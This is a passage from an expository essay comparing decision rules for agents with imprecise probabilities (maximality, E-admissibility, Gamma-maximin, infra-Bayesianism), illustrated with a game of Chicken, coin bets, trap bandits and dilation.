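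Ties cause a smaller difference between the rules. If the narrow set extended to exactly q = 1/6, firm would still pass the every-prior rule, because it would never be worse than flexible and would be better at almost every prior in the set. Maximality and E-admissibility would still permit flexible, because the two options are equally good at 1/6.

### A coin with an uncertain bias

*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the rules by applying them to an agent's choice among six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%.

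| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Value at 28% | Value at 70% | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | no |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | no | no |

No bet pays at least as much as another on both heads and tails, so dominance in every state eliminates none of them. We find the E-admissible bets by checking which bet is best at each probability. Bet 2 is best below 40%, bet 3 between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 above that. Bet 6 would overtake bet 1 above 75%, but no prior in the set assigns a probability that high.

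Maximality eliminates bet 6 because bet 1 is better throughout the range, and it eliminates bet 4 because bet 5 is better throughout. Bet 5 survives because no single bet is better than it throughout the range. Bet 2 is better only below 41.25%, bet 3 only above 35% and bet 1 only above 58.75%. At every probability, though, at least one of these three is better than bet 5.

Only bet 5 eliminates bet 4. If bet 5 were unavailable, maximality would permit bet 4, whereas E-admissibility would reject it either way.

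Troffaes doubts that bet 5 should count as optimal. If the agent takes bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80%, it can expect 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 on tails, which is more than 2.35 either way. Without a lottery, though, bet 5 has some appeal as the only one that guarantees 2.35. (It is also the bet that Gamma-maximin selects, since it has the best worst case.)

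### The leaky commitment

Every E-admissible option is maximal. Suppose option a is best under some prior p in the credal set. Then no alternative has higher expected utility than a under p, so none has higher expected utility under every prior, and a is maximal.

When there are only two options, a and b, the converse also holds. If a is maximal, then b is not better than a under every prior, so a is at least as good as b under some prior. Since b is the only alternative, a is best under that prior and therefore E-admissible.

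With three or more options, the second argument fails, because a may need a different prior for each rival. A new option in Chicken shows this. Suppose the agent binds itself to dare but leaves itself an exit that works 39% of the time. Against a stubborn counterpart, it swerves and gets 1 when the exit works, and otherwise crashes and gets −9, for an average of 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × (−9) = −5.1. Some responsive counterparts get wind of the exit and hold out for better terms, so assume that the agent averages 3.9 against responsive counterparts and not 5. Call this option leaky. Its expected utility is

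(1 − q) × 3.9 + q × (−5.1) = 3.9 − 9q.

| q | Firm | Conditional | Leaky | Flexible | Fair coin: firm or conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 3.375 | 3.45 | 2.9 | 3.84 |
| 0.13 (firm and conditional cross) | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 3.17 |
| 0.40 | −0.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.95 |

Leaky is maximal on the wide set because it beats conditional and flexible at q = 0.05 and firm at q = 0.40. But firm is better than leaky whenever q is below 0.22, and conditional is better than leaky whenever q is above about 0.062. Together these ranges cover the whole set, so leaky is never best and is not E-admissible. Flexible is neither maximal nor E-admissible, because conditional beats it throughout the set.

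Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, also picture a credal set as a committee. An option is E-admissible if some member thinks it is the best available. It is maximal if, for each rival, some member likes it at least as much, even if these members disagree with one another. Leaky is maximal because of two members, one who thinks stubborn counterparts are rare and another who thinks they are common.

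Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that limits how far apart the supporting priors may be. It is E-admissibility when the limit is zero and maximality when there is no limit. Leaky matches conditional only when q is at most 0.062 and matches firm only when q is at least 0.22, so this rule permits leaky only if the priors may differ in q by about 0.16, which is a lot for a set only 0.35 wide.

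### What lotteries change

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and binds itself to be firm on heads and conditional on tails. Its expected utility is

½(5 − 14q) + ½(3.5 − 2.5q) = 4.25 − 8.25q,

which exceeds leaky's by 0.35 + 0.75q. The toss is therefore better than leaky under every prior, and leaky is no longer maximal once the toss is available. It is better against each type of counterpart too, with 4.25 against 3.9 for responsive ones and −4 against −5.1 for stubborn ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a theorem by David Pearce which shows that this is no accident. If an option is not best under any probability distribution whatsoever, some lottery over a finite list of options is better than it in every state.

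A similar result holds for credal sets. Suppose that a is not best under any prior in the set. Imagine a game in which the agent chooses a lottery over the other options, trying to maximise its advantage over a, while an opponent chooses a prior from the set to minimise that advantage. If the opponent has to choose first, the agent can always respond with an option that beats a. The minimax theorem says that, when the credal set is closed and convex, the agent does just as well if it chooses first. So there is one lottery that beats a under every prior. ("Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" that it contains its own boundary. Both the wide set and the narrow set are closed and convex.)

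The two rules therefore coincide when the agent can randomise and its credal set is closed and convex. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) credit this result to Walley in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. They extended it to sets that exclude their whole boundary, provided that the agent chooses among lotteries over a finite list of options. They also found that the rules can differ when a set includes only some of its boundary.

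Their counterexample has three states with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. One option pays 0.2 for sure. Another pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, so it is worth p1. The third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states, so it is worth 0.2 − 2p1 + p2. Every prior in the set has p1 at most 1/3 and p2 at most 2p1, with p2 equal to 2p1 only if p1 is greater than 0.2.

The third option is worth as much as the sure payment only when p2 = 2p1. Within the set, this happens only where p1 is above 0.2, and there the second option is better, so the third option is never best. It is still maximal, even though the agent can randomise, because no lottery over the other two options beats it at every prior in the set. If the lottery gives the second option any chance, it does worse than the third option at some priors with p1 below 0.2 and p2 just short of 2p1. Without the second option, the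 lottery is just the sure payment, which ties with the third option wherever p2 = 2p1.

Adding the single prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three options are worth 0.2, makes the third option E-admissible but does not change which options are maximal. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility does not in general reduce to pairwise comparisons, even when the agent can randomise. This matters to the theory, but an agent that can barely say whether its range for q ends at 0.40 or 0.45 will not know whether the range includes the endpoint.

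In practice, the lottery itself also has to be credible. The figure of 4.25 − 8.25q assumes that the counterpart learns the result of the coin toss before moving. If a responsive counterpart knows only that a coin will decide, it may gamble that it is facing the conditional commitment. Both sides also need a source of randomness that neither can rig.

An option can beat leaky and still fail the every-prior rule. The fair coin toss does, because at q = 0.40 it is worth 0.95 and flexible is worth 2.2. The earlier lottery, with a 9% chance of firm and a 91% chance of conditional, passes the rule and also beats leaky under every prior in the wide set.

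A rule can permit two options without permitting a coin toss between them. In Troffaes's example, both rules permit bets 1 and 2. A fair coin toss between them is worth 2 however the coin being bet on lands, but bet 5 is worth 2.35 either way, so neither rule permits the toss. Jansen and colleagues prove that a lottery is E-admissible only if all the options it might select are best under the same prior. Bets 1 and 2 are never both best under the same prior, but firm and conditional meet the condition because they tie for best at q = 0.13.

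### Should a credal set be convex?

Suppose the agent consults two forecasters and has no reason to trust one more than the other. One gives q = 0.05 and the other q = 0.40. Should its credal set also include 0.25, which neither of them believes?

Adding mixtures of the priors to the set doesn't change what the every-prior rule or maximality permits, because a mixture never overturns a preference that all the priors share. It can change what E-admissibility permits. Seidenfeld and colleagues show how to construct, for any prior, a small menu that reveals whether the set contains it. For q = 0.25, the menu might be a sure payment of 0.25, a bet that pays 1 if the counterpart is stubborn, and a bet that pays 1/3 if it is responsive. All three are worth 0.25 at q = 0.25. At any higher q the first bet is worth more than the sure payment, and at any lower q the second bet is. E-admissibility therefore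 permits the sure payment only if the set contains 0.25. An agent with the wide set may take it, but an agent with only the two forecasts may not.

Levi and Walley both required credal sets to be convex. Seidenfeld and colleagues argue against this requirement with a medical example. Expert 1 thinks a patient has a 40% chance of having an allergy and the day has a 20% chance of being sunny, while expert 2 puts these chances at 60% and 80%. Both regard the two events as independent. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 is the reverse. A third plan is to use treatment 1 if it is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, with 0.01 subtracted from the value of the outcome.

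| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert thinks the weather plan is best, because both think it wastes money on irrelevant information. But allergy and sunshine are correlated under the even mixture, which makes the plan best there. Requiring the credal set to be convex therefore makes the plan E-admissible.

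There is a case for the mixture, though. Expert 2 thought that sun was four times as likely as expert 1 did. If an agent trusted the two experts equally and then saw the sun come out, it should now give expert 2 a weight of 80%, which raises its probability for the allergy from 50% to 56%. Treating the weather as evidence about which expert to believe makes sense only if being right about the weather is a sign of being right about allergies. It probably isn't for two doctors, but it might be for two forecasting models trained on different data, where success in one area could reflect better data overall. So it seems better to ask why the priors disagree than to require convexity always or never.

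The example also shows that whether the two rules agree depends on convexity. With only the two experts' priors, the weather plan is not best under either prior. But at least one expert values each lottery between the two treatments at 0.50 or less, so no such lottery beats the plan under both priors, and the plan is still maximal.

In *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, De Bock and de Cooman (2021) study the kind of irrelevance that Seidenfeld meant one of his examples to capture. They find that it has very strong consequences and suggest that it could serve as an argument for E-admissibility. An agent that wants to treat some facts as wholly irrelevant to a decision would then have a reason to prefer that rule.

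### The axioms behind each rule

We can also choose between the rules by comparing the general principles each one satisfies. Seidenfeld and colleagues give axioms for choosing whatever is best under some prior in a set of any shape. Their axioms include the following.

- Adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option acceptable. (This is Sen's "property alpha".)
- Removing rejected options from a menu never makes another rejected option acceptable.
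- Mixing every option with the same extra option, in the same proportion, does not change which options are acceptable.
- If an option is unacceptable when lotteries over the menu are available, it is also unacceptable when they are not.

The remaining axioms concern continuity and dominance. E-admissibility satisfies all the axioms. Conversely, any agent that satisfies them chooses as if it had a set of priors, subject to a technical qualification about utilities that may vary slightly from state to state. Maximality violates the axiom about lotteries. For example, it rejects leaky when the coin toss is available but permits it otherwise. Gamma-maximin violates the axiom about mixing in an extra option.

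De Bock characterises both rules within a single framework. Each rule follows from some shared background conditions and one further axiom of its own. The further axiom for E-admissibility is a version of the axiom about lotteries. The one for maximality is that an option is acceptable on a menu exactly when it is acceptable in a pairwise choice against each of the other options. An agent that satisfies the background conditions and both further axioms must maximise expected utility under a single prior.

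An agent with several priors therefore has to give up one of two attractive principles. The first is that choices from a menu should follow from pairwise choices, which requires the agent to permit leaky because it survives every pairwise comparison. The second is that an option should never become permissible just because a lottery is unavailable, which requires the agent to reject leaky. I think neither principle is obvious enough to settle the matter without looking at what the agent can do.

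### Choosing among many commitments

The case for E-admissibility is easiest to make when the agent can bind itself to a lottery. Maximality and E-admissibility then agree if the credal set is closed and convex, so the agent gives up nothing by using E-admissibility, the stricter rule. It also gives the agent a simple way to justify its choice to whoever it acts for. The agent can name a reasonable prior under which no other commitment on its list was better, which it cannot do for leaky.

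Under E-admissibility, an agent that cannot randomise may have to discard an option even though no available alternative is sure to be better. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, the agent can take a sure payment of 0.4 or one of two bets. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, the other pays 1 if it doesn't, and the probability of the event lies between 25% and 75%. At every probability in this range, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so the sure payment is not E-admissible. Choosing between the bets by a fair coin toss would have an expected value of 0.5 at every probability, but the agent cannot do this. Whichever bet it takes may be worth only 0.25 in expectation, so neither bet is sure to be better than the payment, and the agent may keep the payment under maximality.

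Leaky illustrates a weakness of maximality. Replacing it with conditional loses the agent at most 0.075 and can gain it 2.2. Maximality still permits leaky, because even a tiny advantage under a single prior is enough. With hundreds of possible commitments, many of those it permits may have only such small advantages.

An agent that writes its own commitments will never have a complete list of options. Under both maximality and E-admissibility, it can safely discard options as it goes, because adding more never makes a rejected one permissible. The options it keeps are only provisionally permissible, since a commitment it thinks of later may rule them out.

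Neither rule clearly takes less computation. Troffaes counts n² − n comparisons for maximality with n options, or 9,900 for a hundred commitments. Each comparison usually requires solving a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem). E-admissibility needs only a hundred linear programs, though each one is larger. An agent can first discard any option whose highest expected utility is below another's lowest. This takes two calculations per option and never removes anything that either rule would keep. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal options first and then testing only those for E-admissibility. An agent's owner may find it easier to say which options to reject from a few sample menus than to write down a credal set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) gives an algorithm that extends such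 a list of judgements to new choices.

Neither rule determines when to leave the default, so an agent could combine one of them with the every-prior rule. Of the firm, conditional and leaky commitments, only the conditional one passes the every-prior rule on the wide set, so the agent has nothing left to decide. With a longer list, several commitments might pass. The agent would then use maximality or E-admissibility to narrow them down, and would still need a way to choose among those that remain.

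With maximality, the order of the two steps does not matter. If a commitment passes the every-prior rule, any commitment that beats it under every prior also passes. Removing the failures first therefore never removes a commitment that would have eliminated one that passes.

The order in which the agent applies E-admissibility and the every-prior rule can matter. Suppose a milder commitment is worth 3.6 − 3.4q. It passes the every-prior rule on the wide set, since it is worth 0.04 more than flexible even at q = 0.40. Firm beats it when q is below 0.132 and conditional beats it when q is above 0.111, so it is not E-admissible on the full menu. But if the agent first removes firm for failing the every-prior rule, the milder commitment becomes the best remaining option at q = 0.05, and E-admissibility permits it. The agent then keeps this commitment only because it has already ruled out a riskier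 one. Lotteries remove this discrepancy too. A lottery with a 7% chance of firm and a 93% chance of conditional beats the milder commitment under every prior in the wide set. The lottery therefore also passes the every-prior rule, and the agent rejects the milder commitment in either order.

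## Gamma-maximin judges a commitment by its worst prior

An agent that has narrowed its list of commitments may still have several left, and it can only take one of them. Gamma-maximin nearly always picks one. The agent finds the lowest expected utility that each option has anywhere in the credal set, and chooses the option for which this number is highest. In the earlier notation, it picks the option a with the highest value of

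min over p in C of E_p[u(a)].

An option's floor is its lowest expected payoff across the set of priors, which statisticians denote by Gamma. In Chicken, the firm, flexible and conditional options all get worse as q rises, so each has its floor at the highest q in the set.

| Option | Floor, narrow set | Floor, wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Flexible | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Conditional | 3.125 | 2.5 |

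Under Gamma-maximin, the agent chooses the conditional commitment on both sets. If it cannot write a conditional commitment, it commits firmly on the narrow set and stays flexible on the wide one, which agrees with the every-prior rule.

The rule can be pictured as a game in which the agent chooses an option and an adversary then picks the prior in the set that is worst for the agent. The adversary chooses only the probability q, not the counterpart's type. This separates Gamma-maximin from an older rule by the statistician Abraham Wald, which *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* classes among the rules for complete ignorance. Wald's rule compares worst outcomes and ignores probabilities, so it would score firm at −9 even if only one counterpart in a million were stubborn.

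The adversary picks q = 0.40 against all three options above, so the agent acts like a Bayesian who is sure that q is 0.40. In Troffaes's coin bets, different options have different worst priors. The adversary picks a 28% chance of heads against a bet on heads and a 70% chance against a bet on tails, so the agent gains by hedging. The lottery between bets 2 and 3 guarantees 2.4, while the best single bet guarantees only 2.35. Moving first does not help the adversary, because its best choice is a 40% chance of heads, and the agent can still get 2.4 against that.

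Statisticians call such a prior least favourable. Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer, in *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization Beyond Computation*, compute least favourable priors by linear programming and characterise when randomising helps under Gamma-maximin. It doesn't help in Chicken, because the options share a worst prior and a lottery's floor is therefore the average of their floors. If the agent can randomise and its credal set is closed and convex, the Gamma-maximin choice maximises expected utility under the least favourable prior, so it is also E-admissible. Without lotteries, the Gamma-maximin choice may not be E-admissible, as with the earlier bet that guarantees 2.35.

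### A settlement that most priors oppose

A commitment that passes the every-prior rule never has a lower floor than the default. For every p in C,

E_p[u(commit)] ≥ E_p[u(default)] ≥ the default's floor,

so the lowest value on the left is at least the default's floor as well. The two floors may be equal. If the set ran all the way to q = 1, conditional and flexible would both have a floor of 1, and Gamma-maximin would be indifferent between them even though conditional is better at every lower q.

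The converse fails, as the mediator's guarantee of 2.5 suggested. Suppose the counterpart offers the agent a fixed settlement worth 2.4 if the agent binds itself now, and the only alternative is to stay flexible. The settlement has the higher floor, 2.4 against 2.2, so signing is the Gamma-maximin choice. But staying flexible is worth 3 − 2q, which is more than 2.4 whenever q is below 0.3, as it is in five sevenths of the wide set. By signing, the agent gains at most 0.2 and may give up 0.5.

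In fact, the agent would sign for anything above 2.2, whereas the every-prior rule would have it hold out for 2.9. A counterpart that knew the agent's credal set could offer 2.21 and keep the rest. (The same readiness to take a sure thing can make an agent give in to threats.)

If conditional is also available, it beats the settlement of 2.4 under every prior, and the problem disappears. The problem returns if the counterpart raises the offer to 2.6, because Gamma-maximin then prefers the settlement to conditional, although the settlement is worse than flexible whenever q is below 0.2. An agent that combines the two rules should therefore apply the every-prior rule first and use Gamma-maximin only to choose among the commitments that pass. On the wide set, it would then choose conditional. In the opposite order, it would select the settlement, reject it for failing the every-prior rule, and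 end up flexible, which is worse than conditional under every prior.

More doubt makes an agent with the every-prior rule slower to bind itself, but it can lead a Gamma-maximin agent to accept even a low guaranteed payoff. Suppose the agent loses confidence in its estimates and extends the wide set up to q = 0.9. Flexible's floor drops to 1.2 and conditional's to 1.25, so a Gamma-maximin agent would now bind itself to a settlement worth 1.3.

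The main objection to Gamma-maximin is that it ignores every prior except the worst, which usually sits at the edge of the set, where the agent has the least reason to trust its judgement. If the set stops at q = 0.29, flexible's floor is 2.42 and the agent turns down the settlement of 2.4. If it stops at 0.31, the floor is 2.38 and the agent signs. The every-prior rule is also sensitive to where the set stops, but under that rule an edge prior can only veto a commitment, while under Gamma-maximin it can lead the agent to make one.

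In return, the agent gets a definite answer and a guarantee. If the right value of q is anywhere in the wide set, conditional is worth at least 2.5, and no other option on the original list has as high a minimum. The guarantee may matter more than the average to an agent that a single bad agreement could ruin, though its utilities would presumably reflect some of that risk already.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes a milder rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best values. Staying flexible is worth between 2.2 and 2.9 on the wide set, so an agent using this rule signs for 2.4 only if it puts more than 71% of the weight on the worst value. Another milder rule minimises the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available option. Signing has a largest regret of 0.5 and staying flexible one of 0.2, so an agent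 using this rule declines the settlement. But adding a third option can reverse the rule's ranking of the first two.

### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived Gamma-maximin from conditions on an agent's preferences. The familiar conditions are that the agent can rank any two options, that its rankings are transitive and continuous, and that it never prefers an option that is worse in every state. The two distinctive conditions concern mixtures of options.

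The first is uncertainty aversion, meaning that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet that pays 1 on blue and a bet that pays 1 on yellow each have a floor of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a one in three chance of winning, no matter what the urn contains. An uncertainty-averse agent may value this lack of ambiguity.

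The second condition is certainty-independence. If the agent prefers one option to another, it still does after each is mixed in the same proportion with the same sure payment. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any option, including a risky one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it compares floors over some closed and convex set of priors. This set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all options. The theorem does not require the set to match the evidence. An agent that behaves as if q might be 0.40 may believe this, or it may just be timid.

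Bewley's rule leaves some pairs of options unranked but keeps the full independence condition, while Gamma-maximin ranks all options but keeps independence only for sure payments. Teddy Seidenfeld draws a similar contrast between Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility, which satisfies the mixing axiom but gives no single ranking that holds on every menu. He favours E-admissibility because an agent without full independence can plan one thing and then do another, or pay to avoid information.

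### Would the agent appoint a delegate like itself?

Suppose an agent must decide, before it knows what its delegate will face, how the delegate should choose. With probability one half, the delegate must choose between the settlement worth 2.4 and staying flexible. Otherwise the delegate has no choice to make, and the agent receives an insurance policy that pays 2 if the counterpart is stubborn and nothing if it is responsive.

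- With a delegate that would sign, the agent expects ½ × 2.4 + ½ × 2q = 1.2 + q, which has a floor of 1.25.
- With a delegate that would stay flexible, it expects ½(3 − 2q) + ½ × 2q = 1.5 under every prior.

Under Gamma-maximin, the agent should appoint the delegate that would stay flexible. But an agent that followed Gamma-maximin and faced the choice itself would sign. The insurance does well exactly where staying flexible does badly, and certainty-independence doesn't cover mixtures of this kind.

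Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a theory self-undermining when it rules out its own way of choosing. They show that any violation of full independence produces such a case. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, an agent is equally likely to face either of two choices between bets. The two bets that Gamma-maximin picks average 5 in every state, while the two it rejects average 6.

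*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), an earlier draft, argues that a theory that forbids its own use cannot be correct, because if a theory correctly identifies which choices are permissible, using it can hardly be impermissible. The draft also considers decisions with two options and two states, where every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a probability range from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, an agent does better in expectation, by Gamma-maximin's own standard, if it maximises expected utility at the midpoint, 0.2, than if it follows Gamma-maximin.

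That draft made the same charge against maximality and E-admissibility, but the 2025 paper softens it. Judged by E-admissibility itself, some strategies that comply with it are acceptable, namely those that maximise expected utility under the same prior from the set, whichever decision comes up. Switching between priors from one decision to the next is not acceptable, and choosing at random among the permitted options often isn't either. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how much this still differs from starting with a single prior.

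Pettigrew and colleagues establish the objection for Gamma-maximin only under certain kinds of uncertainty about which decisions will come up. A defender can reply that a good rule for acting now need not be a good rule for writing instructions. That reply won't help an AI that commits itself by writing instructions for a successor, because it has to decide what the successor should do in situations that neither of them has met. A better reply is to apply Gamma-maximin only once, to the agent's whole policy.

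### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, does roughly this. It starts from a problem with Bayesian learning. The strongest guarantees for a Bayesian agent assume that one of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly. But an agent is only a small part of the world, which may also contain other agents as complex as itself, so it cannot store an exact description of everything. If all its hypotheses are wrong, it may still become very confident in one of them.

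An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, such as "at most a quarter of the balls are red". It can be true but leave much unspecified. The agent evaluates a policy by its worst expected value over the set. It can still assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses when it has grounds to.

The unusual part is how the agent learns. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each element of the agent's beliefs as a probability distribution μ with a scale factor λ and an offset b. It gives a return f the value

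λE_μ[f] + b.

When an infra-Bayesian agent observes something, it restricts μ to the branch that occurred. Unlike a Bayesian, which would forget the other branches, it adds their expected return to b and then rescales everything.

Suppose the agent in the insurance example learns that it faces the settlement after all. For each q, the branch with the insurance would have contributed ½ × 2q = q, so the offset includes q. Before rescaling, signing is then worth 1.2 + q and staying flexible is worth 1.5, the same as before the observation, so the agent stays flexible as planned. An agent that updated each prior in the ordinary way would drop the insurance from its calculation and sign.

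If the updateless agent with the wide set chooses the policy with the highest floor, that policy will be conditional.

### Testing the worst-case agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working version of such an agent and tested it on small problems, mostly bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between arms that give random rewards. As a check, they first gave it a single distribution, and its behaviour exactly matched that of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

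Next they gave the agent a range for each arm's probability. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism resets both probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because its lowest possible probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. At worst, it loses an expected 0.3 a round compared with pulling the other arm, while always pulling arm 1 could lose 0.5. The comparison slightly favors the agent, because each of its Bayesian rivals is certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2. Arm 2 is not better under every prior, so an agent whose default was arm 1 would stay with it under the every-prior rule.

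They also tried Newcomb's problem. One box visibly holds $1, and another holds $10 only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the $1 behind. Taking only the second box earns more on average when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at that threshold. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests whether it can handle an environment that reacts to its policy rather than whether it can do worst-case reasoning.

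The trap bandit is the most informative experiment. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that sometimes yields −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worst. The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is risky. Greedy ones take the action with the highest expected value, and those that use Thompson sampling act on a hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs. Regret is measured against an agent that knows which world it is in.

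| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
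| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian, because it hardly ever pulls the better arm.

The regret figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm, or an expected loss of 10. Pulling the better arm gains 0.4 a round in a safe world, so a Bayesian agent that had identified that arm would avoid it if the agent gave the risky world a probability of even about 4%. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from a confidently wrong prior, but modest doubt in an ordinary prior would probably have protected it here too.

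Gamma-maximin also has an advantage over the every-prior rule in the trap bandit. If the agent pulls the higher-reward arm by default, the every-prior rule keeps it there, because switching lowers its reward by 0.4 a round in a safe world. Gamma-maximin gives the default no special status, so it can move an agent away from a dangerous one.

These are still toy problems. The agent handles only a finite number of outcomes and a few hypotheses, and its decisions do not change the state of its environment. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

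### Rare disasters under a trusted prior

Like the every-prior rule, Gamma-maximin guards against unfavorable probabilities but not unfavorable outcomes, so on the narrow set it ranks firm above flexible despite the crashes. An agent that cares about the worst cases could instead compare the average of the worst 15% of outcomes. At q = 0.15, that average is −9 for firm and 1 for flexible.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) combine caution about the distribution with caution about outcomes in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They apply Gamma-maximin to the part of a loss that exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold to minimise the average of the worst losses. One setting controls how much of the tail counts, and another, α, controls the size of the credal set. The rule reduces to ordinary Gamma-maximin if all losses count, and to caution about outcomes alone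 if the set shrinks to a single distribution.

Their method also gives one way to decide where the credal set should end. It keeps every distribution that fits the relevant data at least α times as well as the best-fitting one. Suppose an agent has met three counterparts from the same source and all of them swerved. The best-fitting value is q = 0, and any other value of q fits the data (1 − q)³ times as well. With α = 0.5 the set runs up to about 0.21, and with α = 0.6 up to about 0.16, which is just low enough for firm to pass the every-prior rule. After thirty such meetings, firm passes for any α above about 0.004. The choice of α is as arbitrary as any other cutoff, but it matters less as evidence accumulates.

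In tests on increasingly corrupted medical images, this method matched or beat its competitors on the worst losses. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs when the corruption was mild and lower when it was severe.

Löhr and colleagues also ran a simulated driving task in which a short route passes through three hazardous cells. The short route is better on average than the safe detour, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. An agent that maximised expected reward under its best estimate always took the short route. A second agent also relied on a single estimate but was cautious about the worst outcomes. It took the short route until its data included a crash, because until then it estimated the risk at zero. A third agent, cautious about both the worst outcomes and the estimate itself, never crashed. Plain Gamma-maximin, which is cautious only about the estimate, would have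 avoided the short route only while data were scarce. Once the agent knew the crash rate well, its credal set would have been narrow, and it would have taken the short route for its better average.

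## Binding before learning

More data narrowed the credal set in the driving task, but some evidence widens it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight and offers the agent a bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. An unfamiliar machine in the next room has a lamp on it. The agent knows only that the lamp is on with probability r, between 0.1 and 0.9, and that the lamp is independent of the coin. Before the agent decides whether to bet, an honest observer will tell it whether the two matched, either heads with the lamp on or tails with the lamp off.

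The probability of a match is ½r + ½(1 − r) = ½, whatever r is. The probability of heads given a match is therefore ½r ÷ ½ = r, and the probability of heads given a mismatch is 1 − r. Either report widens the agent's probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which statisticians call dilation. The agent can know in advance that it will be less sure after the report, even though it updates every prior in the set correctly. This happens because a match is good evidence of heads if the lamp is probably on and of tails if it is probably off, and the agent can't say which is the case.

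Before the report, the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 under every prior. After either report, it is worth between −0.35 and 0.45, depending on the prior, so a Gamma-maximin agent declines and gets 0. The agent can foresee this. If it binds itself beforehand to take the bet whatever the report, it gains 0.05 under every prior compared with its default, so binding satisfies the every-prior rule. Nobody is watching the agent, and neither the coin nor the lamp reacts to what it does, so its only reason to bind itself is to stop its later self from declining.

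| Plan | Value | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only after a match | 0.5r − 0.225 | −0.175 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | 0.275 − 0.5r | 0.225 | 0.025 | −0.175 |

An agent with one prior has no use for such a commitment. If it is sure that r is 0.9, it bets after a match, declines after a mismatch and expects 0.225, which is more than it would expect from betting blindly. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that seeing evidence before choosing never lowers such an agent's expected payoff. The agent can choose the best act for each possible observation, and on average this does at least as well as any single act chosen in advance. So the claim that giving up options can't help against the weather depends on the agent having a single prior.

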